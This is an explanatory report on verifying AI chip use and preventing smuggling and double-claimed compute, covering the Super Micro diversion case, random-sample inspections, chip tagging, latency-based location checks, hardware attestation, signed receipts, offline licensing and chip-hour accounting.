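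One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, which is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, and the company is not a defendant. Its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

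If the allegations are right, the same serial number could refer to both a replica in a warehouse and a working server in China. An inspector who compared the labels with the purchase records would have found that they matched, so labels can't reliably identify machines if they can be moved from one to another.

Switching the machine on is a better test, because a non-working replica fails at once and software on a real server can read the number that the manufacturer burned into each chip. However, somebody could have altered the software to report a false number. A chip with a device key can prove its identity by signing a new message from the inspector, which a replica cannot do.

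Shavit's inspections combine several of these checks. The inspector confirms that the chip has the requested serial number, which also shows that the owner has not resold it. The inspector then reads its activity log and looks for signs of tampering. Remote checks would be cheaper, but Shavit accepts that an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features. Most such attacks cause damage that a later inspection would probably reveal. Owners who do not want inspectors in their buildings could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

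### Sixty random checks

Inspectors can check a random sample of servers instead of opening every one. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 servers, but 500 of them (5%) are missing or are in another company's hall, where that company has also declared them. Each server picked at random has a 95% chance of being where it should be, so the chance that 60 picks are all in order is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Checking 60 servers therefore gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one problem.

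If a share d of the entries is false, the number of checks needed for a probability p of finding at least one is

checks = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − d)

| False entries | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Checking a sample of 60 servers works about as well for a fleet of a million as for one of 10,000, so sampling suits large operators.

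Random inspections are a poor way to catch small frauds. One double-listed rack of 72 chips in a fleet of 100,000 makes up 0.072% of the entries, and an inspector would need to check about 4,160 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one from that rack. If both owners listed the rack under its real ID numbers, comparing their lists would reveal it immediately. Inspections are more useful when the ID numbers are false.

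The result also depends on whether inspectors recognise a false entry. If they recognise only half of the replicas, 5% of false entries has the same effect as 2.5%, and the chance that sixty checks find one drops to 78%. If they read only the labels, they will find none of the well-labelled replicas, however many servers they check.

The inspector has to choose which machines to check, and only after the owner has submitted the list. Notice must also be short. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits need not be random, and that owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

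### How many inspectors the world would need

Shavit uses the same reasoning to estimate how many inspections would catch a forbidden training run anywhere in the world. Each chip would save a fingerprint of its work at random moments, and an inspector who found one from the forbidden run would have evidence. The number of chips to check in each round is at least

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − d × q)] × (Tm / T)

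where d = H / (a × T × C) and q = 1 − e^(−f × Tm).

H is the size of the run in operations, a is the number of operations one chip performs in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. Dividing H by a × T gives the number of chips the run needs, and dividing that by C, the total number of chips, gives the share d of chips that took part. Inspectors make one round every Tm days. Each chip saves f fingerprints a day on average, and q is the chance that it saved at least one between rounds. The last factor, Tm / T, reduces the work per round when a run lasts through several rounds.

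Shavit assumed 10 million chips, over five times the world's stock in 2022, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of the time. Inspections had to have a 90% chance of catching a 30-day training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Such a run would need roughly 1,270 chips, or 0.0127% of the total. If each chip logs a fingerprint every ten days on average, then q, the chance that a chip used in the run logged at least one during it, is 95%. The formula then gives about 19,000 checks every 30 days, or 232,000 a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector per year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

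The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit of 10^25 operations. A fingerprint from the first 10^25 operations does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped at the limit. The guarantee also depends on the chips keeping these fingerprints and on the directory listing every chip.

The same visits would also check the directory's accuracy. If about 1,600 of its 10 million entries were false, inspectors making 19,000 random checks a month would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them each month.

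Today's stock of AI chips is about the size that Shavit imagined. For a run of fixed size, the number of checks grows with the world's total computing power, not the number of chips. Shavit's 10 million fast chips equal 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the actual stock above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put it at around 20 million in May. The stock grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*.

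At that rate it would have reached about 38 million by early December 2026, and the same calculation would give about 290 inspectors, rising to more than 900 a year later. The comparison is rough, since Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations and Shavit counted 16-bit ones. Raising the target to 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws, would cut the number tenfold, to about 30 today. The number of inspectors needed therefore depends mostly on how small a run the authority wants to catch.

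### One set of chips shown to two inspectors

Suppose companies A and B each declare 500 servers but own only 800 between them. Both have labelled the same 200 servers as their own. An inspector visits A on Monday and finds 500 servers. The companies then move the shared 200 to B, where the inspector finds 500 on Thursday.

Two teams visiting A and B on the same morning would catch them. If the shared servers were at A, B would be 200 short, or 40% of its list, and ten random checks at B would have only a 0.6% chance of missing the gap. Simultaneous visits need more staff and must cover every company that might lend equipment to another.

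Shavit addresses a similar problem in training runs, where several owners might each lend a few chips to a forbidden project so that an audit of any one owner would find very little. Shavit proposes treating all owners' chips as a single pool and sampling from it. Drawing one sample and checking all of it on the same day would also stop A and B from passing servers back and forth.

Where simultaneous visits are impractical, inspectors can put a numbered, tamper-evident seal on each server at A. If a server were then moved to B, inspectors there on Thursday would find either the seal or the damage from removing it. They would have to seal every declared server, because the companies could move any that had no seal. Shavit's neutral site has a similar effect for the servers taken there, since they cannot be shown to inspectors in a company's data hall at the same time.

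Secure identities solve most of the problem. If every chip reports a number that nobody can change, an inspector at B will see when a chip is already listed under A, regardless of its label or the date of the visit.

### A ban on untagged chips

Arms control has a related technique, called tagging, for limits on items that are easy to move. Suppose a treaty allows a country 10,000 AI chips. An inspector who finds 7,000 in one hall can't tell whether the country is within the limit, because it may have 3,000 others or 30,000. Without tags, proving a breach would mean counting all the chips at once.

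The authority issues exactly 10,000 tags, and the country attaches one to each permitted chip. Any chip without a tag is then a violation, so an inspector can prove a breach by finding a single untagged chip, without knowing the total. Inspectors can therefore enforce the limit by random sampling. If 5% of the chips in a hall have no tag, sixty random checks will find at least one with a probability of about 95%.

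The method fails if someone can copy a tag, move it to another chip without leaving a trace, or persuade the authority to issue too many. The labels in the server case could have been moved this way. An identifier inside the chip, backed by a device key, is harder to move than anything attached to the outside. Preventing the authority from issuing too many tags is another case of the double-issuance problem and requires a tag registry.

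According to Eastland, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" because she wanted to know which country each chip goes to. Tags that enforce a cap serve a different purpose and need not reveal a chip's location.

Governments would have to deal with chips sold before the scheme began, perhaps by giving owners a year to register and tag them. After that, untagged chips would be illegal. Shavit expects that many older chips lack the necessary security features and can't be retrofitted, so some would need external seals. Tagging would not help inspectors find a hidden data centre, but it would make the evidence conclusive once they were inside.

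### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

A verifier can check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a reply after t milliseconds means that the chip is at most 150 × t kilometres from the server.

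If the trusted server is in Singapore and the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,200 kilometres. That rules out the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the limit is 3,750 kilometres, and the chip may be in China or near the server on a congested network. Delay can therefore prove that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside.

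The result is too coarse to identify a building. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the limit, and signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance is usually well below the limit. More trusted servers narrow the area, but they cannot distinguish two data centres in the same city.

A smuggler could leave a small relay in Singapore that forwards the question to a chip in China. Sending the question there and the answer back would add at least 13 milliseconds, so a relay can only make the chip look further away. This holds as long as the key exists only inside the chip, because a computer in Singapore with an extracted key could answer for a chip anywhere.

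Network response times can expose a double claim when the two claimed locations are far apart. If one owner lists a chip in Singapore and another lists the same chip in Frankfurt, about 10,000 kilometres away, the chip cannot answer trusted servers in both cities within 10 milliseconds. Response times cannot settle a dispute between two companies that list the same chip in the same building.

A commercial version already operates. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates chips' locations from server data and communication delays, and covers more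 than 100,000 chips. That is a small part of a world stock equal to tens of millions of H100s. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a timetable or its exact method for verifying location during audits, and that the number of chips covered does not measure how well the system prevents diversion.

The industry has mainly objected on grounds of feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America, which relayed an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Foster has an interest in the bill,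 but Nvidia's decision to impose its own tracking eight months after the association's letter weakens the objection, at least for recent chips.

Privacy is a separate concern, because Fleet Intelligence sends data from customers' servers to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. A customer may worry about what Nvidia, or the US government, could learn about its business. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia's software only reads data and its code is open, so customers can see what it collects. A location check needs much less data. The trusted server needs the chip's identity and response time, and it could report to the regulator only whether the chip was inside its permitted region. Customers could fairly object if a location law were used to justify collecting anything more.

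Sellers may also fear losing customers to suppliers whose chips nobody tracks. Shavit argues that verification could help chipmakers, because governments that cannot check how buyers use chips may ban the sales altogether. This argument is strongest for buyers who would otherwise face a ban. A European cloud company that can already buy freely gains little from being monitored.

Some chips will fail to respond to a status check because of a broken network connection, even though their owners have followed the rules. The March version of the Chip Security Act allows for faults by giving companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they report that it could not confirm a chip's status. Some secure data centres have no outside connection and would need inspectors.

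A chip that passes every location check may be used by someone the registry does not list. TecnoAndroid points out that a company can use chips abroad without importing any components. An operator in Malaysia could keep each chip at its registered location and promise the same hours on it to two developers.

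## Attestations signed by the hardware

To check whether an operator has promised two developers the same hours on one chip, a verifier needs a record of who used the chip and when. The operator's logs are weak evidence because the operator can edit them. A chip with a device key can sign a record that nobody can forge without that key. Today's chips sign statements about their identity and software, but signed records of their work exist mainly as designs.

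### One challenge and one reply

Suppose a verifier wants to confirm that chip 5 in rack 217 is genuine. During manufacture, the maker placed a device key in the chip and signed a certificate for that key. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's post on Nvidia's forum, describes the five steps of a remote attestation.

1. The verifier picks a random number, which engineers call a nonce, and sends it to the server that houses the chip.
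2. The server passes the nonce to the chip. A small management processor on the chip signs it together with hashes of the software in use.
3. The verifier obtains the chip's certificate. It checks that a chain of signatures leads back to the maker and that the maker has not revoked any of them.
4. The verifier uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the chip's reply.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with the maker's reference values for approved software.

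Without the nonce, an owner could save one reply, sell the chip and keep presenting the saved reply for years. The check for revoked certificates needs the same protection, because the maker may have withdrawn a certificate after an old "good" answer. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* therefore includes a test that the revocation answer contains the nonce from the request. A verifier concerned about double claims would also look up the chip's key in the chip registry to see who owns it.

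Nvidia's *Attestation Examples* covers single chips and groups of chips from the company's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the later Blackwell generation. Baker and colleagues report that Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced similar security features. Attestation also extends to some of the parts that connect AI chips. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists a switch and several network processors, including BlueField-3.

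Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes how the BlueField-3 processor's device keys are arranged in layers. The factory stores one certificate in write-protected memory, and the processor creates others each time it starts. It signs its replies with the key that belongs to the last of these certificates. The processor also has spare slots for customers' certificates, and an authority could in principle use one to mark a device it had registered.

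On Nvidia's AI chips, the signature covers the nonce and hashes of the driver, which the server uses to control the chip, and the VBIOS, which starts the chip up. It does not cover the customer's name, the job or the number of hours. The nonce proves that the chip replied after the verifier sent the challenge, but not what the chip did before or afterwards.

A failed check is weaker evidence than a successful one. Nvidia warns that some Hopper chips can fail the check because of a legitimate repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the measurements, and older drivers do not recognise the new values. A verifier should therefore investigate a failure before treating it as tampering.

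### Naming the claimant, the period and the place

Suppose developers B and C both claim rack 217 for March. The verifier sends each of them a challenge, and each forwards it to the rack's operator. The chips sign both challenges, and both replies pass because the chips are genuine whichever developer forwarded the challenge.

The verifier can add the missing details by computing the nonce as a hash of a random number, the claimant's name and the period, such as "developer B, March". The chip would still sign a nonce for developer C, but a verifier that received both would have signed replies from one chip for two developers in the same month. If B and C report to different verifiers, the verifiers have to compare their replies. A stricter design would make the chip refuse to sign for C after signing for B, which requires new software and memory that survives a restart.

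The reply must also come from the chip whose location is being checked. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a timed reply can mislead when nothing identifies the chip that sent it. A machine in a forbidden country can forward the challenge to a permitted machine near the verifier, and the permitted machine answers in time. Signing the reply with a device key prevents this, but customers cannot get signed replies from some rented chips.

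For those chips, the paper replaces the key with a physical fingerprint, a map of the delays measured at each of the chip's processing units. The verifier records the map when it first registers the chip. Another chip would not reproduce the map, so a reply that includes it has to come from the registered chip. The guarantees are weaker than a device key's, but customers can use the method without special access to the machine.

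### Challenges to every chip at the same moment

Challenging all declared chips at once has the same advantage as simultaneous inspections. If the verifier challenged them one at a time, an operator could lend most of them to an undeclared project and reconnect each when its turn came. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a data-centre operator could prove that all the chips it bought for a site are currently networked together, which would show that none had gone elsewhere.

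Challenges, like inspections, should come at unpredictable times. If an operator lends out a group of chips half the time, the chance that ten randomly timed challenges all miss the absence is about 0.1%.

Signing takes so little time that a shared chip could answer two verifiers almost at once. Suppose rival states X and Y each challenge 500 chips at noon, without showing each other their lists, and 200 chips are on both. All 1,000 replies could arrive on time from only 800 chips. Baker and colleagues mention a harder test, in which monitoring devices send a cluster enough data to fill its memory and check that it can return the data. If X and Y did this simultaneously, each with its own random data, a shared chip would have room for only one set.

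An operator might try to keep the overflow on ordinary storage drives, so each verifier would have to request random pieces of the data and set a deadline too short for fetching them from a drive. The test also interrupts the chips' work, which limits how often anyone can run it. Baker and colleagues add that randomly timed queries may not suit data centres cut off from outside networks for security.

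### The fields of a receipt

Unlike a challenge, which covers one moment, a receipt covers a period of work. A receipt needs at least seven fields to be useful against double claims. The table shows three invented receipts for the same chip.

| Field | B's first receipt | C's receipt | B's second receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 217-05 | 217-05 | 217-05 |
| Start | 1 March, 00:00 | 3 March, 00:00 | 9 March, 00:00 |
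| End | 4 March, 00:00 | 6 March, 00:00 | 12 March, 00:00 |
| Operations | 2.5 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| Hash of the workload | 9c41… | e07b… | 51d8… |
| Developer | B | C | B |
| Running counter | 41 | 42 | 44 |

B's first receipt and C's receipt both cover 3 March, which could be innocent because two jobs can share a chip. Suppose the chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. Over the five days (432,000 seconds) that the two receipts together span, it could have done at most 4.32 × 10^20 operations. The receipts claim 5 × 10^20, so at least one is false. If each had claimed 2 × 10^20, the total would have been possible, and the verifier would have to ask how the two jobs shared the chip.

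The counter rises by one with each receipt, so the jump from 42 to 44 means somebody has withheld number 43. The missing receipt probably covers work between 6 and 9 March. If two different receipts had the same number, the verifier would suspect that somebody had copied the device key or reset the chip to an earlier state.

An operator that withholds only the latest receipt leaves no gap in the numbering. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip store a secure count of the records it has signed, and report the count with a nonce so that nobody can substitute an old report. If the chip reports 45 and the verifier holds receipts only up to 44, one is missing. A chip could keep this count by permanently burning tiny fuses, so that nobody could lower it.

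The reliability of the other fields also depends on where their contents come from. If the operator can set the chip's clock, it can date C's job to a week when the chip was idle. If the operator types in the developer's name, it can attribute B's work to C. B could prevent this by signing the job before it starts and having the chip copy the signature into the receipt.

Current chips already count some of their own operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 has such counters but considers them the weakest basis for receipts, because they were built to find faults and can be accessed through the chip's firmware. Ansari concludes that secure counting on the chip still needs research and development.

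### A separate processor beside each chip

The most detailed designs for receipts are called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. In the version that Petrie and colleagues describe, a small "guarantee processor" sits between an AI chip and everything outside it, and can read the data and instructions that pass through. A secure enclosure surrounds the two processors and erases the signing key if anyone tampers with the enclosure. Because the guarantee processor is simpler than the AI chip, its designers could publish the full design for rival states to check.

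Manufacturers could build the processor into new AI chips or add it to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour replacing the network card, because data travelling between servers has to pass through it and other manufacturers can make one. They mention an existing prototype that relies on detailed measurements of power use.

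Counting operations across a cluster is harder than adding up each chip's total, because chips constantly exchange partial results. Suppose chip P does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip Q, which does another 1,000 and sends the result back. If each chip passes on only a single running total, Q sends back 3,000 and P adds its own 2,000 again, giving a count of 5,000 when the true figure is 3,000.

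Petrie and Aarne avoid this error by keeping a separate entry for every chip that contributed. P's log starts with "P: 2,000". Q copies that entry and adds "Q: 1,000". When the log returns to P, its guarantee processor compares the entries and keeps the higher number for each chip, so P still has 2,000 and Q has 1,000. A log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips in a large cluster exchange. The count can miss work that never feeds into a result, such as failed attempts at generating training text.

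A developer could also try to leave out earlier work. Suppose its licence allows any number of runs of up to 10^26 operations each. It could train a model to the limit, save it, and load the saved model, disguised as training data, into a supposedly new run. Ten such runs would amount to one run of 10^27 operations, although each would look lawful.

The guarantee processor would therefore hash all outside data and add the hash and the amount of data to the log. An auditor could then confirm that they had inspected data with that hash. Alternatively, the rules could require that an auditor or a public blockchain had recorded the same hash three months earlier. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with this delay a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations in steps of 10^26. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without either check, but the log would keep a running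 total to prevent a developer from bringing in a hidden model piece by piece.

### Combining receipts without hiding a duplicate

Guarantee processors can combine many receipts into one that reveals less. Suppose three groups of chips contributed 1, 2 and 3 × 10^25 operations to a model. A processor can combine their receipts into one showing that the model took 6 × 10^25 operations, then replace that with one showing only that it took less than 10^26. Petrie and colleagues value this because a developer can prove that it obeyed a limit without revealing the size of its run.

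The loss of detail makes double claims harder to detect. If developer A presents two statements of "less than 10^26", a verifier cannot tell whether both cover the same chip-hours. The verifier could tell from the detailed logs, which have a separate entry for each chip in each session. Petrie and Aarne attach the detailed log to exported data so that later totals do not count the same work twice.

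Suppose A trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 10^25 to make each of two versions. The two certificates show 7 × 10^25 each, or 14 × 10^25 in all, but both logs include the base model's entries, so the real total is 8 × 10^25. The authority has to decide whether A's allowance must cover the base model once or twice. Under either rule, the guarantee processors should compare the logs before they discard the details.

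### Certificates for whole workloads

Baker and colleagues describe a related design that uses security features inside the AI chips instead of separate processors. The chips sign a workload certificate, which can attest that a model came from certain code and data or that it produced a given output. A limited open-source version exists.

When loading a job, the developer declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the model and data will be. The chips' system software compares this declaration with the code and the run itself, and the chips sign the result. Watching only the cluster's final output would not be enough, because a developer could hide a forbidden model inside files that look like ordinary results.

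A developer could also mix compliant chips with others that do not keep records. Baker and colleagues therefore want each chip to check that the others in its cluster are running the required software. Chips could also record chip-hours on each certificate. An operator who hid a certificate would then have unexplained hours when the verifier added up the total. Recognising the real model and data when a developer disguises them is harder, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open technical problem.

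### Permissions that expire

Receipts can reveal a double claim after the work is done, while offline licensing can stop the work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that allows a chip to do a set amount of work. After that, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets another licence.

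Suppose an authority grants developer A an allowance of 6 × 10^25 operations, spread evenly over 10,000 chips. Each chip would need a licence for 6 × 10^21 operations, enough for about 69 days at 10^15 operations per second. The steps for one chip might be as follows.

1. The chip produces its identity number and a fresh random number.
2. The authority checks that A has enough of its allowance left, deducts 6 × 10^21 operations, and signs a licence containing both numbers and the permitted amount.
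3. The chip checks the signature and both numbers, then runs at full speed until it has done the permitted work.

If A copies the licence to another chip, the identity number will not match. If A loads it into the same chip again, the random number will be out of date. A could use the licensed work for run 18 instead of run 17, but it could not complete both on these chips. The authority can therefore enforce the total without knowing which run the chips are doing, as long as its records prevent it from issuing too many licences.

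A licence can instead last for a fixed time. Petrie and Aarne warn that if a chip measures time by counting its own working cycles, an operator could leave it idle and secretly save the remaining time. Usage reports might reduce that risk. Petrie and Aarne also note that if a chip needs a new licence every three months, its operator could ignore a rule change for that long, but frequent renewals are a burden. Licences do not need an internet connection, and one-way data links could deliver them to isolated data centres without letting any data out.

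Some existing chips might support a basic version. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes adding offline licensing through a firmware update, which could be possible within a year on chips with three common features. The chip must check that its firmware is genuine, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. An operator could otherwise reinstall firmware that did not require licences, if the second feature were missing, or erase the record of a used licence, if the third were.

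*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends chips that need periodic authorisation, as a supplement to export controls. It accepts that firmware will not provide perfect security, but expects such measures to reduce the number of working smuggled chips. Ansari describes a hardware design that would be harder to bypass, with 10,000 security blocks spread across each chip, all checking licences independently. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

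### Older chips and the chip maker

Adding features to new chips does not change the chips that companies have already installed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The changeover would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts. Separate devices fitted to existing machines might be ready in two to four years, if they prove easy to integrate.

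Replacing older chips sooner would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Until owners replace or modify the older chips, a developer could do a licensed run on new chips and repeat it on old ones that issue no receipts.

Even on new chips, an attestation relies on the honesty of the company that certified the device key. A dishonest maker could certify keys that exist only in software, and that software could then answer challenges as if it were a real chip. Intel offers a service that checks a server's main processor and its Nvidia chips together, but it sends the evidence from the Nvidia chips to Nvidia's own verification service. If Nvidia's service fails, Intel issues no attestation, and a delay can cause the nonce to expire.

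Two companies that trust Nvidia may accept attestations signed by its chips, but rival states probably would not. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each state monitoring production publish its own list of device keys, so that outsiders can compare the lists. A key that the maker had secretly added would be missing from the other lists. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could take over the authority to approve a chip's software by revoking the maker's keys, and could take apart a random sample of chips to check that they match the published design.

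Owners with physical access to their chips may also be able to defeat these protections, so attestations need support from inspections and other independent evidence.

### Remote shutdown and surveillance

Hardware that signs receipts could help a government monitor chip users, and a chip that needs a licence could stop working if the issuer refused to renew it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system of this kind would have significant potential for abuse. They reply that owners could use flexHEGs only to verify claims, with no ability to stop a chip, so governments would gain no new power to coerce users. They also argue that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. This second argument is weaker, since a system that collects reliable records could make surveillance much cheaper.

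Petrie and colleagues originally planned to avoid the problem by having chips enforce every rule internally and never report to anyone. They now think this is infeasible for early versions, partly because inspectors would need to know who owned the chips and where they were. They would instead limit what a receipt reveals. Owners would normally choose whether to send a receipt, although a government could compel them to.

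Where chips do enforce rules, the designers would require several parties to approve each change. If five of seven states had to sign each new rule, no single state could impose one, and any three could block it. But if the chips also needed five signatures for each licence renewal, any three states could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Petrie and Aarne consider a minimum level of performance that nobody could revoke, but then nobody could repair a security flaw in that minimum version without the users' cooperation.

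Baker and colleagues propose another arrangement, in which a developer's own country issues the licences from a few known chips. The other side would monitor every licence those chips issue but could not veto any. The country would keep spare issuing chips in secure places in case somebody sabotaged the first ones.

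## Accounting for chip-hours so that none is declared twice

Few chips can produce signed records of their work, so a verifier who suspects two developers of claiming the same chip-hours has to compare the developers' declarations with what the chips could have done.

### Two customers and 7.2 million chip-hours

A cloud provider with 10,000 chips has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours to sell in a 30-day month. If customer A declares using 5.0 million and customer B declares using 3.5 million, the total is 8.5 million, so at least 1.3 million of the declared hours must be false or claimed twice.

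Suppose instead that A declares 4.0 million chip-hours and B declares 3.0 million. The total of 7.0 million is within the supply, so it passes the check. But A's claim covers all 10,000 chips for the first 400 hours of the month, and B's covers all 10,000 from hour 301 to hour 600. Both customers claim hours 301 to 400, an overlap of 1.0 million chip-hours. Together they used at most 6.0 million, and nobody has accounted for the last 120 hours of the month. A verifier who looked only at the total would think 0.2 million chip-hours were unexplained, when the true figure is at least 1.2 million.

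Claimants therefore need to support their totals with records for each chip and each period. The simplest version is a table with one row for every chip in every hour. Each claimant enters the share of that hour it used, and the shares in a row may not add up to more than one. The rows for hours 301 to 400 would each contain two claims to a full hour, so the overlap would be obvious. The table would have 7.2 million rows, which an ordinary laptop can handle. A small overlap could still go unnoticed if A and B each claimed half of an hour and meant the same half, but shorter periods would reduce it.

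This table reveals when two customers have claimed the same chip-hour, but it does not show that the chip did the declared work in that hour.

### Three ways to measure what the chips did

Baker and colleagues have the verifier estimate how much compute a set of chips supplied and how much of it the declared jobs account for. (Chips missing from the directory are a separate problem.) The main difficulty is that it is hard to tell from outside how fast a chip is calculating. Its utilisation, the share of its top speed that it achieves, can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the software.

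The first of the three methods that Baker and colleagues compare is to count chip-hours. Electricity meters on the servers show when the chips were active, and cameras and tamper-evident packaging protect the meters. The verifier then converts the declared operations into hours:

hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour, and a developer spent 5.0 million chip-hours on a run of 9 × 10^24 operations. The chips' actual utilisation was therefore 50%, a level that Baker and colleagues say training runs commonly reach. The verifier does not know this figure, so the result of its calculation depends on the utilisation it assumes.

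| Utilisation the verifier assumes | Hours explained | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.25 million | The developer could hide 1.25 million hours of other work |
| 50% | 5.0 million | The declaration matches the hours |
| 60% | 4.17 million | An honest developer cannot explain 0.83 million hours |

Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high utilisation, so that a developer cannot gain hidden hours by being more efficient than the verifier expected. This exposes honest developers with less efficient software to false suspicion. To reduce that risk, the verifier could assume a utilisation that others have achieved on similar jobs and help the developer reach it.

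The second method estimates operations from electrical power. The verifier records each chip's power draw, multiplies it by the number of operations the chip performs per joule, and adds up the results over the month. A chip that draws 700 watts for an hour uses 2.52 million joules. At 10^12 operations per joule, it would have done about 2.5 × 10^18 operations.

The weak point is the number of operations per joule, which varies with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the clock speed, the temperature and the age of the chip. Weather can also affect it. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. An error of 20% in operations per joule would amount to 1.44 million chip-hours at the example provider, more than the overlap between A and B.

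Measuring power at each chip gives better results than measuring it for a whole building, where the verifier has to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. But it may require installing thousands of devices inside the servers. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

In the third method, the verifier looks for a job's physical signature, such as its pattern of power use or data traffic over time. The verifier runs the declared job on similar trusted hardware, records the pattern, and counts the chip-hours that match it. A developer might be able to compress a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern, and Baker and colleagues call for research on whether this is feasible. Signatures can still help with the first method, because if a developer beats the assumed utilisation with a better algorithm, the job may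 show an unfamiliar pattern.

### Two servers that hide half their work

The same power reading could correspond to one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was answering users' questions. Baker and colleagues show how an operator could exploit this with two servers that are good at different tasks. The numbers below are how many operations each server could have done, given its power readings.

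| Server | If it was training | If it was answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 |

The operator declares that server 1 did 100 operations of training and server 2 did 100 operations of answering questions. It can produce genuine results for both jobs, and both declarations fit the power readings. In reality, the operator swapped the jobs because each server was better at the other one, so it did 200 operations of each kind. Half the work remains secret, although the operator declared every server-hour exactly once.

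The verifier can prevent this by rejecting inefficient assignments. If swapping the two jobs would have produced more of both, the operator has to explain why it did not swap them. The rule places little burden on honest operators, because they also want to get the most from their servers. Some exceptions are legitimate, such as a service that runs its chips less efficiently to give users faster answers.

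### Operations that the chips repeat

Chips often do more operations than a training run seems to need. Training calculates a long series of intermediate results, then works backwards through them to decide how to adjust the model. Storing all these results takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and have the chips recalculate them when needed. Baker and colleagues distinguish model operations, which count each calculation once, from hardware operations, which include the repeats.

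Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^25 model operations, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. A verifier who estimates the total from power readings has to decide whether the extra 5 × 10^24 operations were repeats or a second job. Always allowing 1.5 operations for every one declared would let a developer that avoids recomputation hide 5 × 10^24 operations, while allowing no repeats would make an honest developer that recomputes seem to have hidden that amount.

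Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree a maximum ratio for developers to stay within. A ratio of one would be safest for the verifier but would make training much less efficient. Recomputation is mainly a problem in training, because answering users' questions does not normally involve it. The strictest versions of the first two methods also conflict for training runs, because one assumes the most efficient training possible and the other assumes no recomputation, which efficient training often needs.

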